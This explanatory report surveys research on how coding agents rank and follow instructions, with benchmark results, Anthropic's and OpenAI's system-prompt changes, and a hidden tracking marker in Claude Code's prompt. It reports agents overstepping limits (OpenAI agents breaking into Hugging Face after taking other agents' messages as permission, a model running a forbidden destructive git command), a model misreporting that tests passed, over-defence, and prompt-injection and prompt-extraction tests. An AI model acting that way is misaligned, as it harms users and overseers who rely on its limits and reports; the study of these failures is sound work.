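The rules in IH-Challenge mostly concern the form or content of a response. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into goals, which state what to accomplish, and constraints, which restrict how to do it. In "Summarize this paper in exactly 3 bullets", the goal is to summarize the paper and the constraint is to use exactly 3 bullets. Chen and colleagues found no examples of one goal conflicting with another in IH-Challenge or in HieraSuite, a similar collection from NVIDIA.

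Chen and colleagues cite a real example of such a conflict. In 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Some of those agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

The researchers built 9,544 artificial examples in which the system message and the user message each contain an instruction to transform the other's text. In one, the system message says to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response wraps the user's message in tags without obeying it, and the wrong response is the system message with its case swapped. Ordinary Python code performs both transformations, so nobody has to judge which response is correct.

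They then used direct preference optimization to train two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B-it, to prefer the right response in each pair. They measured the result by dividing a model's score on tasks with a conflict by its score on the same kind of task without one. On four benchmarks, which include rule following, security and tool use, this ratio rose by an average of 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little, rising 1.7 points for Qwen and falling 1.1 for Gemma.

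Surprisingly, training on tag-and-swap puzzles transfers to practical work. In one test case, which is close to what a coding agent does, the user asks for an analysis of a repository whose README contains an instruction to run an installation command. Before the training, Qwen tried to run the command. Afterwards, it summarised the repository and asked the user whether to run the command.

Chen and colleagues also added the new examples to 6,306 pairs from HieraSuite. The ratio was 18.0 points higher for Qwen and 10.5 points higher for Gemma than with the HieraSuite pairs alone. The combined set is two and a half times as large, so its size may explain part of the gain. The study didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models. In a few categories, the models did better when instructions conflicted than when they didn't, which the researchers regard as a sign of over-defence.

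### Where reasoning models fail

A wrong answer doesn't show what went wrong. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Kariyappa and Suh used that text to look for the first step that failed. A model might overlook a relevant instruction, find all the instructions but rank them incorrectly, or reach the right decision and then give an answer that violates it.

They tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on conflicts between a system message and a later user message, with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges in between. The models generally failed more often when the messages were further apart, especially on formatting rules such as letter case or word counts. With no exchanges in between, Qwen mostly ranked the two messages incorrectly. As the gap grew, it increasingly overlooked the system message. Gemma showed the same shift but failed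 less often.

In security conflicts, by contrast, Qwen's failures were mainly ranking errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed slightly more often as the gap grew, and most of its failures came after it had reasoned correctly. In one test, the system message contained a secret access code and told the model not to print it, and the user asked for the system instructions rewritten as pseudocode. The model noted in its reasoning that the access code must not appear, then included it in the pseudocode.

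The reasoning text may not faithfully record how the model reached its answer, and Kariyappa and Suh treat it as evidence rather than proof. They also used a language model to sort the failures. Still, a separate experiment suggests the same weakness when instructions are further apart. They told Gemma to answer only in English and later asked for a reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time with one exchange between the two instructions, and never with eight. When they asked Gemma directly whether the instructions conflicted, it answered correctly almost every time.

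A model that can spot a conflict when asked can check its own work. Kariyappa and Suh tested one monitor that looks for conflicts while the model writes its answer, and another that reviews the draft and has the model rewrite it. Across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the better monitor removed 81% to 99% of the failures on formatting rules. For GPT-5.3, the figure was 86% against fixed attacks but only 45% against attacks that adapted to the defence. Reviewing each draft also delays every answer, and the delays would add up in a coding session with hundreds of model calls.

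### Few roles, many authors

All of this training ranks instructions by role, but a coding tool sends the model text from more authors than there are roles. In the refund task, Claude Code sends text from four authors in the user's role. A model could learn to rank roles perfectly and still have no basis for choosing among those four authors' instructions.

In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a bottleneck: models learn fewer than five levels of priority in training. They propose that the harness number each instruction based on its source and tell the model at the start that lower numbers take priority. A company's security rule could then carry a 1 and a maintainer's indentation preference a 7, even within the same message. The tool maker would define the numbering, so the engineer wouldn't have to label anything.

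Zhang and colleagues built ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks, to test whether models can use such numbers. Half are small Python problems that come with 12 style instructions in four groups. In the indentation group, for example, one instruction may require two spaces and another tabs. Each instruction has its own randomly assigned level, so its position does not indicate its rank. To pass, the code must work and follow every instruction that is not outranked by a conflicting one, about six instructions per problem. The other half adds conflicts of up to seven levels to tasks from 46 real agents.

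No model reached 50% accuracy, and GPT-5.4 scored about 40%. Accuracy fell consistently as the number of levels increased towards 12. The researchers could add levels without adding winning instructions, so the decline comes from the ranking rather than from having more rules to obey. Accuracy also depended on details that should not matter. It dropped by more than 8% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when the researchers changed only the format of the labels, and changing the particular numbers affected models' results even when the order stayed the same.

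The 40% figure sounds worse than it is because the scoring is strict. A model that followed each of six independent instructions 86% of the time would get all six right on only about 40% of problems. The models had also presumably never trained on such labels, and newer ones may do better. But a tool maker who simply added numbers to today's instruction files would be relying on a skill that these models did not have.

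### The ranking applied to the shop

Suppose the shop keeps its rules in AGENTS.md files and the engineer uses Codex with an OpenAI model, so the Model Spec applies. The company has put its rule about secrets in the root file. The table adds two invented conflicts to the two from the original example.

| Conflict | Roles | Result under the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| A comment in charge.py tells agents to commit the payment password; the root file forbids committing secrets | Tool output against user | The root file prevails |
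| OpenAI's developer message limits replies to ten lines; the root file wants each of 20 changed files explained | Developer against user | The ten-line limit prevails |
| A: the engineer wants brief replies; the root file wants every changed file explained | User against user | Open |
| B, if Codex starts in shop/payments: decimals in the root file; cents in the payments file | User against user | Open |
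| B, if Codex starts in shop and the model opens the payments file itself | User against tool output | Decimals by rank, cents by judgement |

The ranking settles the two invented conflicts because the instructions in each come from authors with different roles. It can't settle Conflict A, where both instructions have the same rank. The Model Spec's rule for ties favors the later message, but Codex puts both files in a single message. The engineer can resolve the conflict by adding "explain each file" to the request, which comes in a later message at the same level.

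If Codex starts in shop/payments, Conflict B is unresolved for the same reason. OpenAI predicts that the closer file will take precedence, which would give the right amount here, but that prediction doesn't follow from the levels of authority.

If Codex starts in shop, the ranking points to the wrong answer, because the root file has a user's authority and the payments file, as tool output, has none by default. To get the amount right, the model has to treat the payments file as having implicit authority, or infer that the root rule may not have been meant for this folder. The Model Spec allows both. The code in charge.py should also help, because it is evidence, independent of any instructions, of what the charging function accepts.

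Anthropic's ranking of Anthropic, operators and users doesn't settle Conflict A in Claude Code either, because it doesn't place the maintainers above or below the engineer. The company's administrator acts much like an operator, but the role of the organisation's file doesn't show this, so the model would have to infer from the wording that the file deserves more weight.

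## How reliably agents follow rules from each layer

Most rules in a coding session don't conflict with other instructions. An agent can keep secrets out of a commit and also explain every file it changed, so it doesn't need its trained ranking to choose between these rules, but it may still break either one. Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often coding agents break such rules, and several studies of shorter tasks show how compliance falls as rules accumulate.

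### Rules the agent would have kept anyway

An agent's compliance is evidence that a rule works only if the agent would have acted differently without it. For example, a project instruction file may tell the agent to run the tests after every change. If the agent would have run them anyway, its behavior doesn't show whether it followed the file or ignored it.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed around this problem. The team, led from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, wrote 642 rules, drawing on public CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and contributor files. To learn what models do by default, they ran tasks on nine model versions with the rule left out. When at least five of the nine behaved the same way, the researchers treated that behavior as the default and labeled the rule "against-prior" if it opposed it. They labeled 287 rules this way. Most of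 the other labels came from the team's earlier judgment, and the origin of 36 is unknown.

The test has 60 coding tasks, such as fixing a server bug or updating a web component, each spread over several user messages. Each task comes with 25 to 35 rules, of which 10 to 27 can be scored because the task gives the agent a chance to follow or break them. Twelve models each did every task three times, for a total of 2,160 runs. The runs produced verdicts on 256 different rules.

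For one model, let E be the set of all pass-or-fail verdicts, and let P be the part of E that concerns against-prior rules. Let z be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then:

Accuracy = (sum of z over E) ÷ (number of verdicts in E)

Against-prior accuracy = (sum of z over P) ÷ (number of verdicts in P)

Rules that never came into play in a run count in neither figure. These are eight of the twelve models:

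| Model | Accuracy | Against-prior accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 5.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

Across all twelve, accuracy runs from 72.1% to 85.9% and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. Every model does worse on against-prior rules.

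The gap looks modest because against-prior rules make up about half of the verdicts and count in both columns. If Claude Opus 4.7 had the average share of them, it broke roughly one in five of the rules that went against its habits and one in sixteen of the others. Even the weakest model still kept two thirds of the against-prior rules, so written rules clearly change what agents do.

The direction of this gap is much better established than the percentages. GPT-5.2 acted as judge in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample, the two models agreed on 62.1% of the 116 cases where both gave a clear verdict, only slightly better than chance. But the gap doesn't depend on the judge, since it was larger, at about 13 points, among verdicts that came from a program alone, though these covered a different mix of rules.

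The researchers also chose their 60 tasks from 80 candidates partly by how well each task separated the models, so the rates may not carry over to an ordinary repository. A model's score on the same task varied by an average of 15.6 points between rounds, more than the 13.7-point gap between the best and worst models overall. This evidence is therefore too weak for choosing between neighbours in the table. Newer models have also come out since, and they may well do better.

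### The rules that fail most

Rules that require an action or set a minimum account for 77% of the failures in Harness-IF, mostly because instruction files contain so many such rules. Agents broke 23.8% of them, compared with 20.8% of the rules that forbid something or set a maximum. They broke 9.4% of the rules worded as preferences, perhaps because preferences often match what a model does anyway.

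The difference between the first two kinds matters more to a reviewer than the rates suggest. A file that an agent adds against a rule appears in the diff, but the diff may look normal when the agent skips a required validation step.

Grouped by subject, rules about the agent's output were followed least often, at 70.9%. Eleven of the twelve models did worst on this group, and none reached 80%. In one example, an agent wrote its final reply in the language of the surrounding files although a rule specified another. Agents followed 76.0% of workflow rules, the next lowest rate, and 82.6% of numerical limits. The maintainers' rule in the shop example, to explain every changed file in the final reply, belongs to both of the weaker groups because it requires an action and concerns output.

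### Whether the layer makes a difference

Huang and colleagues placed their rules in five instruction layers and kept the tool maker's default instructions fixed. They also ran a smaller pilot in which two layers contained contradictory instructions. The table gives both sets of results; a lower rank means that agents more often followed that layer over the conflicting one.

| Layer | Rules kept in the main test | Average rank in the conflict pilot |
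|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 83.1% | 3.78 |
| Project instruction file | 79.1% | 2.22 |
| Skill description | 78.6% | 4.56 |
| System prompt | 73.6% | 2.22 |
| User's request | 54.5% | 2.22 |

The middle column doesn't compare the layers fairly, because they carried different rules. The researchers put each rule where somebody might plausibly write it. All the scored rules in the user's request happened to be against-prior, which largely explains the 54.5%.

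The pilot is a better comparison, though a small one. It used nine older model versions and four pairs of contradictory style rules. It tested each pair both ways round, swapping the rules between layers, so a layer couldn't come out ahead merely because it held the rule that models tended to follow anyway. Programs scored every run, and one rule clearly prevailed in 889 of 916.

Huang and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses into strengths. It gives each layer a strength s and estimates the chance that layer i prevails over layer j as:

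e^sᵢ ÷ (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

The strengths were 0.65 for project files, 0.60 for the user's request, 0.57 for the system prompt, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skills. These figures imply that when instructions conflict, an agent follows a project file over a tool description about 76% of the time, over a skill about 87% of the time, and over the user's request about half the time.

The user's request came last in the input but didn't win outright, so the models weren't simply following the latest text. The pilot therefore gives little support to OpenAI's prediction that the closer AGENTS.md prevails because it comes later, although the pilot didn't test two files within one layer. Only six of the nine models individually showed the overall order.

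Project files ranked lower in a second benchmark. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included 32 tasks with one deliberate contradiction each and tested eight models on them. When instructions conflicted, models followed the system prompt over the project file in 61% to 94% of cases, depending on the model, and the user's request over the project file in 67% to 96%. The two studies used different models and small, different sets of conflicts, so it remains unsettled how agents rank project files against other instructions.

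Neither study found that the system prompt or the user's request consistently prevailed, even though models are trained to rank the system message higher. In Ding and colleagues' tests, the user prevailed in 40% to 64% of cases. The outcome depended partly on the stakes. When the system prompt banned "git reset --hard", a command that can destroy work, and the user asked for it, six of the eight models refused every time. Doubao-Seed-1.8 refused in a quarter of cases and ChatGLM-4.6 never did. In some runs, ChatGLM-4.6 checked the repository's status and suggested a backup before running the forbidden command. Models followed the system prompt less reliably when it set a 300-word limit and the user wanted detail, with none keeping to the limit more than 67% of the time.

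Where rules are placed can affect compliance even when no instructions conflict. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a study that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) moved the same block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance rose by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. An organisation that finds the best place for its rules with one model may have to test placement again when it switches to another.

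### From single rules to whole tasks

An engineer usually wants the agent to follow every rule on a task, and a per-rule success rate of about 80% is a poor guide to how often it does. The main part of OctoBench measures both rates. It has 217 tasks in 34 environments, run in three coding harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. People wrote 72 of the tasks, and a model expanded them into the full set. The curators also checked that the rules within each task were compatible.

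Each task has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, about 33 on average and 7,098 in all. To write the checklists, Ding and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.1 on each task 16 times, had a language model propose questions from the logs, and then reviewed the questions with human help. Most of the questions cover formats, style and policies, but some cover whether the agent wrote the required code. Three judge models scored every run.

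The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.6% of the checks on an average task, but it passed every check on only 28.1% of tasks. Across all eight models, the average share of checks passed ranged from 79.8% to 85.6%, and the share of tasks with every check passed ranged from 9.7% to 28.1%. Models that pass similar shares of checks can therefore differ about threefold in how many tasks they complete without failing one.

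Models did much better on checks that came from stored memory than on those from skill files, where Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 58% of cases and MiniMax-M2.1 in 12%. Whole-task success fell as sessions grew longer for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, but this may be because longer sessions contained harder tasks. Success also varied by harness. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check on 40% of tasks in Droid, 28% in Claude Code and 20% in Kilo, though the mix of tasks may have differed.

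### The ten-rule calculation

Simple arithmetic explains much of the distance between single rules and whole tasks. If an agent keeps each of n rules with probability p, and the rules are independent, it keeps all of them with probability pⁿ. For a project with ten rules, the best scores in Harness-IF give:

- 0.859¹⁰ ≈ 0.22, so the agent keeps all ten about 22% of the time;
- 0.786¹⁰ ≈ 0.09, or about 9% of the time, if all ten go against the model's habits.

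To keep all ten on nine tasks out of ten, an agent would have to keep each one about 99% of the time.

Rule violations are rarely independent, so whether an agent breaks one rule usually helps predict whether it will break the next. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check on 28% of OctoBench tasks. With 33 independent checks at 85.6% each, it would have done so on only about 0.6%. Not every check applies in every run, but even 20 checks would give less than 5%. The failures must therefore cluster, with many in some runs and none in others.

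One cause of clustering is that two rules may depend on the same feature of the output. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested combinations of up to twelve writing rules on 15 models and found that a wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on the sentence count. Across all her pairs of rules, though, the average correlation between failures was only 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rules always fail together. Coding rules are probably more entangled, because many of them concern the same file or step. For example, an agent that never writes the changelog breaks every rule about it. Huang and colleagues saw such chains of failures often enough to count each chain as one failure.

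Tasks also differ in difficulty. An agent might follow each rule 99% of the time on half its tasks and 73% of the time on the other half. Its average would be 86%, about the same as the best score in Harness-IF. But it would follow all ten rules on 90% of the easy tasks and 4% of the hard ones, or 47% overall, compared with 22% if it followed each rule 86% of the time on every task.

Following one rule can also make it harder or impossible to follow another. The agent then follows the full set less often than the formula predicts.

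If an agent keeps each of ten rules 85.9% of the time, its chance of keeping all ten could be anywhere from zero to 85.9%, depending on how often failures coincide. The 22% figure, which assumes the rules are independent, is a reference point within that range. The average number of broken rules doesn't require that assumption, because averages add up whether or not the rules are related. It is 1.4 per task at 85.9% and 2.1 at 78.6%.

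### Compliance against the number of rules

The formula also treats p as fixed, but adding rules tends to lower it. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) measured this with 22 rules that a program can check, such as answering in valid JSON, staying under 50 words or using the word "therefore". Each test added between one and twenty randomly chosen rules to a request for advice or a short programming problem. The table shows the average share of rules that each model followed.

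| Rules | Sonnet 4.6, advice | GPT-5-mini, advice | Gemini 2.5 Flash, advice | Sonnet 4.6, code | GPT-5-mini, code | Gemini 2.5 Flash, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 96.4% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 91.4% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 84.5% | 82.3% | 83.7% | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| 16 | 62.1% | 25.9% | 53.5% | 57.7% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 20 | 60.4% | 20.0% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 44.3% | 34.4% |

A randomly drawn set of instructions can include some that no answer could follow together. For example, an instruction to return valid JSON conflicts with nine of the others, such as ending with a "Summary:" line. Anand and Chattaraj list 15 of the 231 pairs as impossible. But giving up four well-chosen instructions would remove every pair on that list, so an answer could still follow at least 16 of 20, or 80%. The impossible pairs alone therefore don't explain scores of 20% to 60%.

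Other pairs of rules can in principle be followed together, but the models failed to do so. Sonnet 4.6 always wrote exactly five bullet points when that was the only rule, and always included a section on assumptions when that was the only rule, but it never did both when given both rules. For Sonnet, 26 of the 216 possible pairs showed this kind of interference. The study gives the rate as about 12%, which is just outside its own confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, so the exact share is doubtful.

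Eliav got much better results from a newer model with easier rules. His prompts asked for a short essay with a set word count, opening word, closing sentence and number of paragraphs, and no exclamation marks. All further rules required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 kept every rule in 93.8% of essays with ten rules, 75.0% with twenty, 23.8% with forty and none with eighty. If it kept or broke each rule independently, it kept each one 99.4% of the time with ten rules and 96.5% with forty, a drop that occurred even though the added rules were easy.

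Vasileva used harder rules, including a requirement that sentences state their own word count, and screened out combinations that contradicted each other. With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, still followed the full set more than half the time with six rules, but twelve of the fifteen models were already below half with three. Adding rules most reduced compliance with those a model must track throughout its answer, such as a word count, and barely affected compliance with a ban on a single word.

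The number of rules in a file is by itself a poor guide to how reliably a model will follow them. A good current model can follow ten simple bans on words, but most of the models Vasileva tested failed to meet three awkward demands on structure. These results come from single answers rather than long coding sessions, so Harness-IF is a closer guide for an agent. Its rates already include the effect of having many rules at once, because every task had at least 25.

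Rewriting a crowded list of rules helps some models follow it. Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet 4.6 group the rules, merge those that overlapped and state which took priority in a conflict. For lists of eight to twenty rules, this raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by about 3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet's. They didn't compare the rewritten lists with lists written by a competent person, so maintainers who already keep their files tidy might gain less.

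### What to rely on a written rule for

A written rule is a good way to change an agent's usual behavior. If maintainers specify a naming style, the agent will follow it most of the time, and a reviewer can easily fix the exceptions. A rule is most useful when it requires something the model wouldn't do by default, but agents also break such rules most often. Maintainers can check whether the model needs a rule by running a few typical tasks without it. If the agent does the right thing each time, the rule may only be making the file longer.

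Agents probably follow "Never commit secrets" more often than the averages above suggest, since models tend to avoid committing secrets by default. But one failure could expose a payment password, so the company still needs the harness to enforce the rule.

For the many rules that fall between these cases, checking the work afterward helps more than wording the rule more strongly. When Ding and colleagues told four models which checks they had failed and had them try again, the share of tasks with a perfect record rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. The best result was still 46%, so the second attempt needs checking too. In the shop, a script could compare the files in the diff with those explained in the final reply and ask the agent to explain any it left out. A test that refunds €19.99 and checks that the charging function receives 1999 would catch the wrong unit, whichever of the two money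 rules the agent had followed.

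## How the tool maker's rules change what engineers see

A script that compares the diff with the final reply can detect that an agent failed to explain a changed file, but not that the tool maker had told the agent to keep its replies short. The tool maker's rules apply to every customer in every session, and few engineers read them. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to explain one of these rules publicly.

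### A word limit in Claude Code

Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this makes it better at hard problems but also uses more output tokens. Anthropic tried to shorten the output through training, interface changes and the system prompt. On April 16, the day it released the model, it added instructions to Claude Code's system prompt to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and the final response to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

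Before adding the limits, Anthropic tested them internally for weeks and found no regression on the evaluations it used. But engineers had been complaining about Claude Code since early March. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20.

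Anthropic doesn't name that evaluation or say how many tasks it contains, and "3%" could mean three percentage points or three per cent of the earlier score. It also says the limits caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so the same two sentences might be less harmful in a different prompt. Still, a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. A drop of this size is easy to miss because scores vary from run to run.

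Anthropic doesn't explain why limiting prose would make code worse. One likely reason is that text between tool calls stays in the model's input and serves as notes. A 25-word limit leaves little room to record, for example, why the model's first two explanations for a bug were wrong.

The other limit affected the engineer directly. An agent that changes 20 files and reports on them in 100 words has five words for each file. The exception allowed a longer report when the task required it, but the model had to decide when it did. An engineer who got a short report couldn't tell whether there was little to report or the agent had left things out.

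Anthropic added the limits because of Opus 4.7's habits, but Claude Code also sent them to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

### Two faults that were not instructions

Anthropic also traced the complaints to two other changes that didn't involve prompt wording. On March 4, it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long thinking had made the interface seem frozen for some people. Anthropic explained the change within the product, and engineers could switch back, but most kept the default and many found the tool less intelligent. It restored the higher setting on April 7.

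On March 26 Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when the engineer came back. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Engineers saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

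Both faults were gone before the word limits took effect. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a six-week episode, and the limits applied only for the last four days, so they can't explain most of the complaints. Those were also the first four days of Opus 4.7, so an engineer who noticed a difference couldn't tell whether the new model or the new prompt had caused it.

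Engineers can detect such changes from their own logs, up to a point. InfoQ describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. An audit like this can show that behavior has changed, but not why. To find the cause, someone needs the prompt so they can remove the suspect line and run the same tasks again.

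A Reddit user claimed that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user countered them with a hook, a script that the harness runs at a fixed point, in this case before every edit. The user reported an improvement, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the report is one person's opinion of their own fix. The user also quoted the phrase "short and concise", not the numerical limits, so Anthropic may have removed the limits and left an older, vaguer request for brevity in place.

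### The controls Anthropic promised

Anthropic promised several changes to how it handles Claude Code's system prompt:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to the prompt.
- It will continue the ablations, to learn what each line does.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- It has added guidance to its own CLAUDE.md so that an instruction meant for one model goes only to that model.
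- Any change that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a waiting period and wider testing.

More of its staff will also use the public build, since many had been using versions meant for testing new features. The fourth control is a rule in an instruction file, so an agent that edits the prompt could still break it.

By July some of this was in place. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic told the programmer and blogger Simon Willison that the system prompt has a code owner, who must approve any change to it, and that each model now has its own version. Wu said the team couldn't be completely confident that a change to the prompt improved the output. The team first tests capability, such as whether the model fixes a bug and passes the tests. It then adds tests for behavior that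 users complain about, such as stopping after two of five parts of a task to ask whether to go on.

The prompt for the newest models was by then 80% shorter. The team had cut many examples and prohibitions, partly because a flat prohibition can conflict with a later instruction from a skill or the user. It had also found instructions that were right only about 90% of the time. One required the model to verify every front-end change, which is excessive when an engineer only wants a word replaced.

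OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6. Willison quotes its results from a sample of internal coding-agent runs, in which leaner system prompts raised evaluation scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI chose the sample, but the direction of the effect fits the finding that models follow each rule less reliably as rules accumulate.

This kind of harm is hard to find by removing one line at a time. If 30 unnecessary lines together lower an evaluation score by 3%, and their effects add up, removing any one of them would raise the score by 0.1%, too little to notice. A tool maker also has to test a much shorter prompt against the full one.

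### The rule against goblins in Codex

OpenAI added its rule to counter a habit that training had accidentally given its models. Starting with GPT-5.1, they increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it.

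To train that personality, OpenAI had used a reward signal, an automatic score that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In 76.2% of the datasets its researchers checked, the signal gave higher scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to outputs for the same task without those words. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose with that prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. According to OpenAI, this happened because some of the model's own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, went into later training data.

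GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause of the goblin references. Employees who tried the model in Codex soon noticed them, and OpenAI added a developer rule against mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The rule appears twice in the same set of instructions, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*.

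A patch like this works immediately and without retraining, but only where the harness sends it, because the model itself is unchanged. Gizmodo describes a Google employee's chat logs in which an agent running GPT-5.5 outside Codex had used "goblin" several times in one day. A team that tries the model in Codex and then moves it to its own harness may therefore see habits that didn't appear during the trial. OpenAI made the lasting fix in training by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the data.

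A mention of goblins in a code comment does little harm. But a tool maker could use the same kind of rule against a worse habit, such as a model's tendency to report that tests passed when it hadn't run them. That rule would be worth having, but agents would still break it sometimes, and engineers who didn't know about the habit would have less reason to check whether the tests had been run.

Outsiders could read the creature rule because Codex's instructions are public. Willison (2026) posted the rule on his blog on April 28. Until OpenAI published its explanation the next day, readers knew the rule's wording but not its purpose. Gizmodo considered whether it was meant to detect prompt injection and decided that it probably wasn't.

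OpenAI also published a command that copies the instructions, deletes every line that mentions goblins and starts Codex with the rest. An engineer can use the same method to remove any other line and see what changes.

### Prompt wording and the security of code

None of these figures measures whether a prompt made the code more or less secure. Anthropic doesn't identify its evaluation, and OpenAI's 10–15% gain is on coding-agent runs in general. Ordinary tests are a poor guide to security because insecure code often passes them. The shop's new refund endpoint could refund the right amount and still let any customer request a refund on someone else's order.

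A tool maker's rule could plausibly affect the security of an agent's code without mentioning security. If a rule asks for the smallest possible change, the model may leave out a permission check that the engineer didn't request. A limit on how much text the model writes between tool calls may discourage it from working out who is allowed to use an endpoint. A general instruction to write secure code could help, or it could have no effect because the model already writes code as securely as it can.

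To find out, a team would give one model the same tasks many times, with and without the line, and keep everything else the same. It would then score each result on whether the code works and whether it has known weaknesses. Both scores are needed because a prompt that makes the model write less code can seem to improve security when it has only reduced how much working software the model produces. The team would have to repeat the test for each model.

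### Who can read the prompt

Like OpenAI, the French company Mistral has published its coding agent's instructions. It released its terminal agent, Vibe, with the main prompts in separate text files, which Willison found easy to read. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat products but not for Claude Code. To read Claude Code's prompts, Willison runs a proxy, a program that records what passes between the tool and Anthropic's servers.

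Companies that build on a model may not see all of its instructions either. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer, although he had sent no system prompt. When he added one telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was evidently adding text above his. Another user extracted what looked like that text, including a setting that made the default level of detail 3 out of 10. Willison thought the extract was probably accurate but couldn't confirm it.

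Publishing a prompt helps only if the published version is the one in use. In July 2025 xAI blamed a series of antisemitic answers from its chatbot Grok on several lines in the system prompt. Willison pointed out that one of those lines had never appeared in the prompts xAI posted on GitHub. He recommended that xAI publish new prompts automatically instead of relying on someone to copy them.

A system prompt can also carry information back to the tool maker. A researcher found that Claude Code 2.1.196 could recognise some of the gateways people route their requests through. *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, a post on the blog of the security vendor Penligent, explains that Claude Code recorded the result in the sentence that gives the model the date. It swapped the apostrophe in "Today's" for a lookalike and sometimes changed the date's hyphens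 to slashes. Clubic's *Du code secret et des marqueurs cachés, voilà comment Anthropic protège Claude* (2026) reports that the marker targeted people who connected through proxies in China or through rival AI laboratories, and that no release note mentioned it.

Anthropic called the marker an experiment, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026). Penligent reports that an Anthropic engineer said the marker was meant to catch unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's output. The engineer dated the experiment to March, whereas Clubic dates it to April. The engineer also expected the July 1 release to remove it. The aims were ordinary commercial ones, and nothing suggests that the marker changed anybody's code, but an engineer who intercepted and read the prompt would have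 seen only the date.

### Credit for commits

Claude Code adds a "Co-Authored-By" line to commits. The engineer using the tool already knows that an AI helped write the code, but reviewers and later maintainers can learn it from this line.

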